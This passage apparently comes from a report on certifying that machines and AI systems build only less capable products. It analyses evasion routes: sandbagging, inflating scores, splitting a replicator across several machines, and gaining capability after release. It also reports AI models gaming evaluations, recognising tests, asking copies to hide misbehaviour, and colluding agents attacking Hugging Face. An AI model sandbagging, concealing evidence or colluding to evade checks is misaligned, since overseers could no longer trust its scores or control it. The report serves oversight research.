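Pressure to be useful requires a little more. Somebody has to reward the builder for how well its products perform, and among the designs that pass, the better performers have to be more dangerous. Mining robots might be like this, since one that makes its own spare parts is more useful than one that has to wait for a delivery, but is also closer to being a replicator. If usefulness and danger have a correlation of ρ among passing designs in the normal model, the most useful of N designs has an expected danger of

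−0.8 + 0.6ρ*z*<sub>N</sub>.

With ρ = 0.5, this is about +0.2 for a thousand designs and +0.7 for a million, both higher than the average for all designs. With ρ = 0, it stays at −0.8. If the more useful designs are safer, searching harder makes the product safer too. So the certifier needs to know what builders are rewarded for as well as what they intend.

Most of the evidence from AI systems fits this kind of pressure. Gui regards the search for answers as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers leaked, not as a sign of intelligence. Thaman compared two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, used exploits in 0.6% of its runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error from rewards, used them in 13.9%. The two also differed in other parts of their later training, so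 rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 72% of the exploits Thaman found, the model explained its reasoning, often presenting the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

Deliberate evasion requires the most of the builder. It must have a goal that a dangerous product would serve, know how the certifier calculates M, predict a design's danger better than the certifier can, and hide its plan. There is some evidence of concealment by AI systems. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught such overt behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

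## Products that score below their real ability when tested

A certifier applies the lower-level rule by comparing two scores, and a score can differ from a machine's real level. Suppose a builder at level 60 submits a product whose real level is 70. If the product scores only 55 when tested, the certifier approves it, and the builder has released a machine more capable than itself.

AI researchers use the term *sandbagging* for performing below one's real ability on a test. The product may hold back on purpose, or its builder may have designed it to behave differently under test, which doesn't require the product to understand what a test is. A low score can also be the tester's fault, since poor instructions, missing tools or too little time can keep a product from showing what it can do.

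The certifier sees the same score of 55 in each case, and even a developer may not know the reason for it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that training meant to remove a dangerous ability can fail, leaving a model that still has the ability but underperforms on tests. Ofria's self-copying programs had no intentions, yet they evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment.

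### Inflating the builder's score

Because the rule compares two scores, raising the builder's works as well as lowering the product's. Take the same builder, with a real level of 60, and the same product, with a real level of 70:

| What happens | Builder's score | Product's score | Does the product pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are accurate | 60 | 70 | No |
| The product scores 15 too low | 60 | 55 | Yes |
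| The builder scores 15 too high | 75 | 70 | Yes |
| Each score is off by 6 | 66 | 64 | Yes |

In general, if the builder's real level is *b* and it scores *u* too high, while the product's real level is *p* and it scores *d* too low, the product passes whenever

*p* − *b* < *u* + *d*.

Only the total error across the builder and the product matters. If all of it is on the builder's side, the product can perform at its full ability when tested, and a certifier who checks the product for sandbagging will find nothing.

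Scores may be inflated without anyone planning it, because developers usually want their systems to score high. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the startup Gray Swan's tests of how often models get a high score without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Simpler measures, such as parameter count, are even easier to inflate. One of the honest models in Taylor and colleagues' experiment was a small model with padding that added parameters without improving its ability.

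The certifier therefore needs to treat cheating by a builder differently from cheating by a product. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was far lower when cheating counted as failure than when it counted as success. The cautious choice is the lower figure for a builder, since it sets the limit on what the builder may release, and the higher figure for a product.

Retesting a machine before it builds anything can make the rule easier to evade. Suppose the minimum step is 5 and a builder at level 100 makes its equal, which hides 5 points, scores 95 and passes. If the certifier retests this product when it becomes a builder, the product can score its true 100 and make another equal that scores 95. The lineage can continue this way forever, with no machine hiding more than 5 points. If the certifier instead holds each machine to its lowest score on record, the tenth generation has to score 50 or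 less. Its members can still have a real level of 100, but they have to hide at least half of it, and the lineage ends within 20 generations if the machines obey the rule.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To sell a car in the United States, its maker must certify that it meets federal emission standards and have a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a common type of air pollutant.

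Road measurements exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the engineers drove set routes in California and took one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. They also tested two of the cars in a California state laboratory. The study was cheap, with funding of about $69,387 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

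The engineers published their results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). Two of the cars they tested were Volkswagens. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. These results raised questions at the EPA and its Californian counterpart, which then uncovered the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* adds that emissions were high both in older cars and in newer ones with a different exhaust treatment system.

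On 18 September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. The notice covered four-cylinder diesels from seven model years, 2009 to 2015. A week later, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015), the agency told all car makers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for "defeat devices", the legal term for such software. In Europe, ICCT (2014) had already reported that a working group of the European Commission was preparing to add road tests to the approval process for new cars. (Hidden and varied tests belong to "Defences against gaming the rule".)

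The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and the cars did run cleanly there. The mistake was to assume that they would run the same way elsewhere. The road study could correct this because anyone with portable instruments could measure a car in ordinary use, and because the harm built up slowly enough that a late discovery was still useful. A certifier can't count on either condition with a replicator. The Slammer worm, for example, spread so fast that measurements in ordinary use would have come too late.

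### Catching models that sandbag

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) credits a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues with coining the term "sandbagging" for AI. It describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. This shows that a model can underperform selectively when told to, but is little evidence of whether one would do so unprompted.

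A second experiment in *Lessons from a Chimp* comes a little closer. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if more than half its answers were correct. The model did worse than it had without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Nobody had told it to give wrong answers, but the researchers had designed the test so that wrong answers served its goal.

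Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well people can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on some tests and three were honest. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging. Both teams had practised on simpler models, but the blue team still missed one sandbagger.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then identified Cedar as a sandbagger, but classified only two of the five models correctly.

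Methods that relied on the models' outputs alone largely failed. Methods that examined the models' internals did better, but harmless quirks the red team had added set off false alarms. Training was by far the most effective method, and a single correct solution to a task from the test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. The blue team ran out of time to try this on every model and task. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have caught the second sandbagger otherwise.

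Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify deceptive models, which the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues is important because a model that sandbags may deceive in other ways. It is less serious for the lower-level rule, because the certifier mainly needs a score that isn't too low, and can get one by training the product before the test, whether or not it was sandbagging. If training adds new ability, the product's score will be higher than it should be, which is the safer error, provided that the certifier doesn't also train the builder before its test and so raise the limit.

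But the institute warns that this kind of training may not work for open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. Designing a new machine is a very open-ended task. Outside testers also often lack the access needed to train a model.

The experiment used only ten models and one blue team. The red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, which is closer to what a malicious developer would do than to a model hiding its ability for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues think a model that had to reason about when to sandbag might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to resist the testers. They also think today's models would probably not get past basic monitoring. But the experiment best represents a builder that deliberately designs a product to fail its test, which is one of the main worries for the lower-level rule.

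### Models that recognise a test

To sandbag without being told when to, a model must recognise that it is being tested. Developers call this *evaluation awareness*. In 2026 Anthropic reported significant rates of it in its model Claude Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always say when it suspected a test. That model's successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

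It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped some substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an experiment, which he or she calls very tentative, where Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same change made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

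Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Performance seemed to depend on what the model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, but the result suggests that a certifier can't correct for awareness of the test by adding a fixed number of points.

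These findings concern models' behavior, not their capabilities, so none of them is a case of sandbagging. But they do affect how long a test stays useful. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), newer models detect tests more easily, so a test that was realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If a machine completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. If it fails, it may be unable to do the task, or unwilling, or in need of better instructions. An honest test score is therefore a lower bound on ability. (Some products also gain ability after the test, which belongs to "Machines that gain capability after certification".)

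To be sure that a product ranks below its builder, the certifier needs to know that the most the product could do is less than the least the builder is certain to be capable of. A test can establish that minimum for the builder, as long as nobody has inflated the score, but it can't establish the product's maximum, because two products that behave identically in every test get the same scores even if one is much more capable outside the tests.

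More testing reduces only the risk that a model scores low by chance. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B failed to replicate in any of its 25 runs. A model with a true success rate of 11% would fail 25 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. With 300 failures in a row, the equivalent success rate would be about 1%. Both calculations assume that the model performed as well as it could and that the test conditions resembled those after release.

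Taylor and colleagues faced the same problem when they wrote the rules of their game. They limited how far an honest model's performance could drop during its preparation, because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability. Even the red team, which had trained these models, could not have proved it.

Developers therefore argue that hidden abilities are unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. This may be a reasonable basis for releasing one model, but the descent argument has to hold for many products in a row, and small chances add up. If each of 20 generations has an independent 5% chance of containing a product that outranks its builder undetected, the chance of at least one such product is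 about 64%.

### Inspecting the machine instead

An inspector can establish some upper limits on a physical machine's abilities with the machine switched off, so underperforming on tests can't hide them. If making a copy takes 50 kilowatt-hours of energy, a product with a 10 kilowatt-hour battery and no way to recharge it can't finish one, whatever its software does. Likewise, a machine with 2 kg of material can't make a 3 kg machine out of it, and an arm whose motors can push with at most 20 newtons of force can't press together parts that need 200.

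A product that lacks energy, materials or strength stays limited only if its surroundings don't supply what it lacks. It can recharge at a socket, take materials from a scrapyard, or have a stronger machine nearby do the pressing it is too weak to do. The inspector therefore has to know where the product will work and what it will find there.

Hardware limits can also be too loose to be useful. An inspector who opened the bonnet of a Volkswagen would have found working emission controls. To work out the car's maximum pollution by examining only the hardware, the inspector would have had to assume that the software always kept those controls turned down. On that assumption, cars with similar controls but no cheating software might fail too.

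Inspection is most convincing for a machine with one job and little software, and least convincing for a general-purpose builder. Freitas and Merkle's medical device, for example, has no machinery for copying itself. But von Neumann's constructor builds whatever its tape describes, so an inspector who examines only its body learns almost nothing about what it will make. What a computer does similarly depends on its software. An inspector can limit its processing power and disconnect it from networks, but a limit on power alone would have to be very strict, since one of the models that copied themselves in Pan and colleagues' tests was small enough to run on a personal computer.

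## Dividing a forbidden capability among several permitted machines

Even a perfectly accurate score measures only one machine working alone. According to the third premise of the descent argument, scoring machines individually is enough, because a group of low-scoring machines is no more dangerous than its members. If the premise is false, a builder forbidden to release a powerful machine can release several weaker ones that do the same work together.

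### When a group can do more than its members

A measure *v* is *additive* if, for any two separate groups of machines A and B,

*v*(A and B together) = *v*(A) + *v*(B).

A property is *super-additive* if a group of machines never has less of it than the sum of what its members have separately, and sometimes has more. Weight is additive. If two robots can each lift 100 kg, the ability to carry a 150 kg beam is super-additive, because the pair can carry the beam but neither robot can carry it alone.

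The premise can fail even when danger is additive, since a thousand slightly dangerous machines may together pose a serious problem. The certifier can address this by adding up the machines' scores and limiting the total. But if danger is super-additive, a group can be very dangerous even when its total score is low.

Chirikjian notes that the degree of self-replication is additive for modular parts but can be super-additive, as with the gears that form a transmission. A certifier who receives the finished machine can allow for this by also counting the work of assembly. But if a builder releases machines separately and they start working together later, the certifier has scored each one before the combination exists.

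### A miner, a parts-maker and an assembler

Suppose that M is the number of functions a machine has, and that a builder with 8 functions wants to release a replicator that needs 9. It can divide them up as follows:

| Machine | Functions | Score | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | Digs ore, sorts it, smelts it | 3 | Yes |
| Parts-maker | Casts metal, cuts it, winds motors | 3 | Yes |
| Assembler | Fetches parts, joins them, loads software | 3 | Yes |
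| Single replicator | All nine | 9 | No |

On a shared site, the miner supplies metal and the parts-maker turns it into parts for all three kinds of machine. The assembler then builds a new miner, a new parts-maker and a new assembler.

No two of them can keep this up. The miner and parts-maker produce a heap of parts, the miner and assembler have metal but nothing to join, and the parts-maker and assembler stop when they run out of metal. If *v* is 1 for a group that can replicate and 0 for any other, then *v* is 0 for every machine and every pair, and 1 for all three. A certifier who tested the machines singly and in pairs would find nothing wrong. (If metal is easy to get nearby, the parts-maker and assembler are enough.)

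A builder might divide the work like this without meaning to evade the rule. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall points out that giving a replicator a second identical constructor doubles its speed but also doubles what it has to copy, so it gains nothing. Adding simpler, faster specialised units does help, provided they all stay busy. In Hall's rough estimates for hypothetical machines that build atom by atom, a single robot arm would take about 28 hours to copy itself, while a system of about 100 specialised assembly lines would take 2 milliseconds.

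Hall concludes that machines sharing a site don't each need to be able to replicate. One kind can make rigid parts smaller than itself, and another can assemble those parts into machines of any size. On Hall's definition, such a system is self-replicating if every kind of machine in it is built by some machine in the system, even if the materials, energy and instructions come from outside.

The miner, parts-maker and assembler meet this definition. All the arrows start at the assembler, and one points back to it. Hall calls a machine with such an arrow a *self-replicating kernel*, because it can copy itself as long as something supplies the parts.

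### Who counts as the builder

The lower-level rule also applies to whatever the three machines build after their release. If only the assembler counts as the builder, it may not build any of the three kinds, because they all score 3, the same as the assembler. If the whole group counts as the builder, its total score is 9, and each new machine scores well below that. The group can then copy itself, one member at a time, without breaking the rule.

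The same question comes up when two machines at level 9 jointly make a machine at level 10. The answer depends on how the certifier scores the pair:

| Score of the joint builders | Limit for two level-9 machines | May they make a level-10 machine? |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest member's | Below 9 | No |
| The sum of the members' | Below 18 | Yes |
| The pair's, tested together | Below whatever the pair scores | Only if the pair scores above 10 |

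The descent argument fails if a group's level is the sum of its members' levels. Two level-9 machines may make two at level 17, which may make two at level 33, which may make two at level 65. Even two level-1 machines may keep making level-1 machines forever, because 1 is less than their sum of 2.

Scoring a group by its strongest member preserves most of the argument, because no group can make anything as strong as its best member. But a weak partner's descendants no longer have to rank below it. A level-9 machine and a level-1 helper may build a level-8 machine. The level-9 machine and the new machine may then build another, and this can continue for as long as the level-9 machine keeps working. Once it stops, the level-8 machines can make nothing above level 7, and the levels start to fall again.

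A literal reading of the rule would be even stricter, because every machine that took part would count as a builder and the product would have to rank below all of them. A factory that used a conveyor belt could then make only things simpler than the belt.

Testing the pair together seems the most accurate option because it measures what the members gain by cooperating. However, levels can rise if the pair does much better than either member. If two level-9 machines score 12 together, each product may be at level 11, and two of those may do better still. The certifier can prevent this by scoring the products together too. The miner, parts-maker and assembler could then make two new machines, with a combined score of 6, but not the third, which would bring the total to 9. But the certifier would have to know which products will end up working together, and a builder could release them years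 apart. Products of unrelated builders could also work together, much as two AGIs with separate origins can, under Alexander's theorem, write one that outranks both.

When deciding what a group of machines may build, using the strongest member's score is the safest of these choices that still lets ordinary factories work. It does not stop a group that has already passed and ignores the rule.

### Machines that make each other

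A group can replicate even if none of its members makes its own kind. In the mature version of Hall's design, assembly lines build robots and the robots build assembly lines, so there is no kernel. *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016) calls such an arrangement a *cyclic fabrication system*, a term from the engineers Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian, who compare these systems to the game of rock-paper-scissors. They suggest a prototype in which a tool made of hardened resin cuts a mould out of wax, and the mould shapes fresh resin into another tool.

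If M gives each kind of machine one fixed score, the lower-level rule forbids these loops no matter how many machines they contain, because scores that fall at every step can't return to the starting value.

A loop can get past the rule if different steps use different measures. Suppose one agency scores robots by their number of parts and another scores assembly lines by the length of their software. If an assembly line has more parts than a robot but shorter software, the first agency would let the line build the robot, and the second would let the robot build the line.

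A loop can also pass when a single certifier uses several tests and requires a product to score lower than its builder on most of them:

| Machine | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A outscores B on tests 1 and 3, B outscores C on tests 1 and 2, and C outscores A on tests 2 and 3. So A may build B, B may build C, and C may build A. A certifier who added up each machine's three scores would find that the totals are equal and forbid every step.

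The rule also has a gap if the loop passes through something that isn't a machine. For example, a certifier might never score a wax mould, although the mould carries the shape of the next tool.

Sitaker recommends separate types for the opposite purpose, to keep replication under control. If A is good at making B, and B at making A, but neither is good at making its own type, people can use either one to make as many of the other as they like without exponential growth. An A that makes ten Bs a week makes 520 in a year. If every machine made ten of the other type each week, one A would grow to more than 1.7 million machines in six weeks.

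According to Sitaker, exponential growth requires both sets of construction programs and all the necessary materials to be available at once, so withholding any of them is enough to prevent it. Sitaker also suggests having a person carry buckets of finished parts from a robot that digs and makes parts to one that assembles them. When the person stops, so does replication. This safeguard costs little, but it depends on nobody automating the carrying. A builder that wanted to save on labour would have an obvious reason to do just that, and a machine that carries buckets would score very low on almost any M. (Design rules that stop subassemblies from working alone belong to "Defences against gaming the rule".)

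### Chips below the limit

US officials faced the same problem in controlling exports of AI chips. They had to decide whether to score each chip alone or count what a buyer could do with many of them. This is not a case of the lower-level rule, because chips don't build other chips.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. DIGITIMES reports that the limits applied to processing power and transmission bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. The threshold for processing power was 4,800 on a scale based on operations per second. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the rules already scored all the chips on one circuit board together. A manufacturer therefore couldn't comply by dividing a powerful processor into several small chips on the same board.

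Nvidia and other chip designers then legally developed products below the limits. Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay under the bandwidth limit, which one might expect to make them harder to combine. The department came to believe that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department announced new tests, which took effect a month later. It dropped the bandwidth test and kept the processing performance threshold of 4,800. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it also added a threshold for *performance density*, a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres, to prevent future workarounds. Export Compliance Daily quotes the department's concern about companies "simply purchasing a larger number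 of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together equal a restricted one. It also reports that officials expected the density test to catch Nvidia's A800 and H800, which the company had developed to comply with the 2022 rules.

Under the 2023 rules, a data-centre chip needed a regular export licence for China if it met either of these conditions:

- processing performance of at least 4,800;
- processing performance of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92.

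A chip with a performance of 1,600 and an area of 270 mm<sup>2</sup> has a density of about 5.93, so it would need a licence. A chip with the same performance and an area of 600 mm<sup>2</sup> would have a density of about 2.7, and these controls would not cover it. CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the performance threshold to 1,600, but that alone would have covered old data-centre chips and gaming chips that they did not want to restrict. Density helps distinguish newer, more efficient chips from those.

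The density test still scores one chip at a time. It is meant to identify the chips that would be most useful in large numbers, but it doesn't measure how many anyone has. Later rules also limit quantities. Since 15 January 2026 the department has considered applications to export some more powerful chips to China case by case, whereas it previously presumed it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.

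Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres that operate as a single pool, so dividing the chips among them doesn't avoid it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate by TechCrunch that 12 million units equals the maximum computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

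Companies don't always export what they are permitted to. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in one quarter but has since stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

Regulators took four years to move from scoring circuit boards to scoring linked data centres. Their current test relies on suppliers finding out who a data centre's customers are and who controls them, which is much harder than reading a chip's specifications. Even so, the regulators have an advantage over a certifier of replicators, because processing performance is additive. The sum for 750 chips is a reasonable guide to the most they could do together. The miner, parts-maker and assembler each score zero for replication, so a certifier who added their scores would get zero even if the three could replicate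 together.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Chips combine because people connect them, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running separately found one another and cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

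OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents began communicating through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, which METR thinks was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

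One agent assigned jobs to others, which often passed parts of those jobs on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. METR says that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others information.

Many agents would achieve more than one agent even without cooperating, because each attempt is another chance to succeed. The shared experiments are stronger evidence of super-additivity, because agents used results that other agents had produced. A certifier who had scored only one agent would have learned little about what several hundred could do together.

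The data for METR's investigation left out a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. These problems make the exact numbers less certain but cast little doubt on the finding that the agents cooperated.

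OpenAI's plan depended on the agents staying separate, but they found a connection that OpenAI had not intended to give them. The incident bears on the third premise because scoring machines one at a time also depends on the machines staying separate. However, the incident did not involve replication, and OpenAI was not applying a lower-level rule.

### The number of possible groups

The obvious response is to score groups as well as individual machines. But *n* products have 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets, counting the empty one. Leaving out the empty subset and the single machines, the number of groups is

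2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1.

Ten products can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form 1,048,555. If each test took an hour and the certifier ran them one after another, twenty products would take about 120 years. For 1,200 products, the number of groups is about 1.7 × 10<sup>361</sup>. Each new product roughly doubles the number of tests, because it could join any existing group.

The certifier can take some shortcuts. If all the products are identical, only the size of the group matters, so 1,200 products need at most 1,200 tests. The certifier could also test only pairs and groups of three. Twenty products form 1,330 such groups. These tests would catch the miner, parts-maker and assembler, but a builder who knew about the limit could divide the work among four machines.

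If adding a machine never makes a group less capable, the certifier could run one test on all the products together, because if the full set can't replicate, no smaller group can. But a large enough collection will probably fail the test. The certifier would then know that some combination is dangerous, but not which products to refuse.

To check for replication in particular, the certifier can use a much faster method based on Hall's arrows. The certifier lists every kind of machine and crosses out any kind that the machines on the list, including that kind itself, couldn't build together. Crossing out one kind may remove a machine needed to build another, so the certifier keeps going through the list until nothing changes. Whatever remains can replicate as a group.

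Suppose the list contains a miner, a parts-maker, an assembler, a truck and a laser. Nothing on the list can build a laser, so the certifier crosses it out. Making the truck requires a laser, so the certifier crosses out the truck next. The remaining three can build one another, so the certifier has found the group without testing every combination. With *n* kinds of machine, this takes at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 checks, or 210 for twenty kinds.

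The method finds only groups that replicate, so it would miss a group that can do some other kind of harm. Like generation rank, it also depends on the certifier knowing everything that the machines could build. (See "Whether a certifier can work out what a design will eventually build".)

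## Machines that gain capability after certification

The miner, parts-maker and assembler keep the scores the certifier gave them, and become dangerous only by working together. A single machine can also become dangerous if it changes after certification. The fourth premise of the descent argument, that a product's score stays accurate after its release, rules this out.

Suppose that a builder at level 60 releases a mining robot that scores 40. The robot could later reach level 70 by any of four routes:

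- **A missing part.** Somebody fits a second arm that the builder left off.
- **New instructions.** Somebody loads software for making motors, and the robot's body stays the same.
- **Learning in use.** The robot gets better at repairs by doing thousands of them. Nobody decides to upgrade it.
- **Self-modification.** The robot rewrites its own control software, or makes a second arm and fits it.

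An inspector who returns a year after certification can see that a robot has a new arm. New software isn't visible, but the inspector can find it by comparing the robot's files with the approved version. Learning changes the robot's memory all the time, so the inspector would always find a difference and couldn't tell from the comparison whether it mattered. Self-modification is the hardest change to police because a robot can do it without a person, so there may be nobody to license or punish.

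### Small gains and growing offspring

Small gains can defeat the rule, just as small amounts of sandbagging can. With a minimum step of 5, a lineage can continue indefinitely if every product gains 5 points after release. If each gains only 4, the levels fall by 1 per generation, and a lineage that starts at level 100 can last 96 generations instead of 20.

The certifier can restore the limit of 20 the same way as for machines that hide their ability, by holding each machine to its lowest score on record when it builds. But this limits only what a machine may build, and the machine itself can still be more dangerous than its score suggests.

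The NASA study's *Theoretical Background* lists ways for a machine to pass on improvements it acquired during its working life, and one of them would exploit this gap. The parent builds its offspring without the improvements but includes them in the offspring's instructions, and the offspring then modifies itself to match. If M measures only the body, the offspring ranks below its parent when tested but later equals it.

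The team also considers imitating plants, which scatter many minimal seeds that grow where they land. It suggests this approach for quickly using up a large, rich environment. Seeds can be small because their surroundings supply most of what the adult needs. The team estimates that describing a random arrangement of the atoms in a 100 kg body would take about 10<sup>28</sup> bits, while human chromosomes hold about 10<sup>10</sup>.

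### A robot without its fuse

In the NASA team's extreme example, a working robot "reproduces" by plugging a fuse into a neighbour that is otherwise complete. Suppose that each finished robot has 1,000 parts. The certifier could score a robot without its fuse in three ways:

| What the certifier scores | Working robot | Robot without a fuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 1,000 | 999 |
| Performance on tests | 100 | 0 |
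| Performance once it has a fuse | 100 | 100 |

Here, counting a machine's parts works better than testing it, although a test usually tells a certifier more. With a minimum step of 50 parts, the builder would have to leave out 50 parts instead of one. A performance test gives no protection, because a robot that can't move scores zero and passes however large the step is.

It is also unclear who built the second robot. If fitting a fuse counts as building, the working robot has made its equal and broken the rule. If a person fits the fuse, no machine has broken the rule, although the result is the same.

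The team says that the complexity in this example lies in the nearly finished machines and that the act of reproduction is trivial. It suggests measuring the complexity of replication by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. Here, the program only has to find a fuse and the holder, then insert the fuse. A certifier could use the same measure to judge how finished a product is. The shorter the program needed to complete it, the stronger the case for scoring it as complete.

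### A constructor with an empty tape

Von Neumann's constructor D, released with its tape slot empty, also needs only one more item to become a replicator. Unlike a fuse, the tape affects what kind of robot the finished machine will be. It determines this almost entirely, because instructions can supply the complexity of whatever a constructor makes. D can make teaspoons with one tape and copies of itself with another.

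The certifier therefore can't score "the finished machine" without choosing a tape. If the certifier assumes the slot will stay empty, D scores close to zero on any test of ability. If the certifier assumes the worst possible tape, every universal constructor gets the highest possible score, so no machine may release one. A general-purpose computer connected to a capable robot arm might be barred for much the same reason.

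Supplying the instructions could take very little time. The NASA team cites an estimate of about a million bits for a version of von Neumann's machine that exists in a grid of cells. A connection carrying a million bits a second would deliver them in one second. For a factory that replicates on the Moon, starting from soil, the team expected the program to need no more than about 10<sup>12</sup> bits, which would take less than three hours to send at 100 million bits a second. Installing the instructions is easy once somebody has them, though the factory would still have to do all the building.

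Keeping the tape from the machine may not be enough either. The NASA team describes work by Laing, who showed in 1976 that a machine can copy itself without a stored description. A built-in routine first makes a small analyser, which moves over the machine and reports each component and its position. The machine then builds a duplicate from the report. In an older scheme by Thatcher, most of the description is in the machine's wiring, and the machine works out the rest. So an inspector who finds the tape slot empty must also check that the machine can't produce a description on its own.

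### Whether self-modification counts as building

The lower-level rule puts no limit on self-modification unless it counts as building.

If self-modification counts as building a machine, each new version of a machine must score lower than the last. This forbids both upgrades and repairs, since a robot works better after it replaces a worn motor. Learning would be nearly impossible, because a robot that starts at level 100 and must drop at least 5 levels with each change can change at most 20 times. If it adjusted its memory every second, it would reach that limit in 20 seconds.

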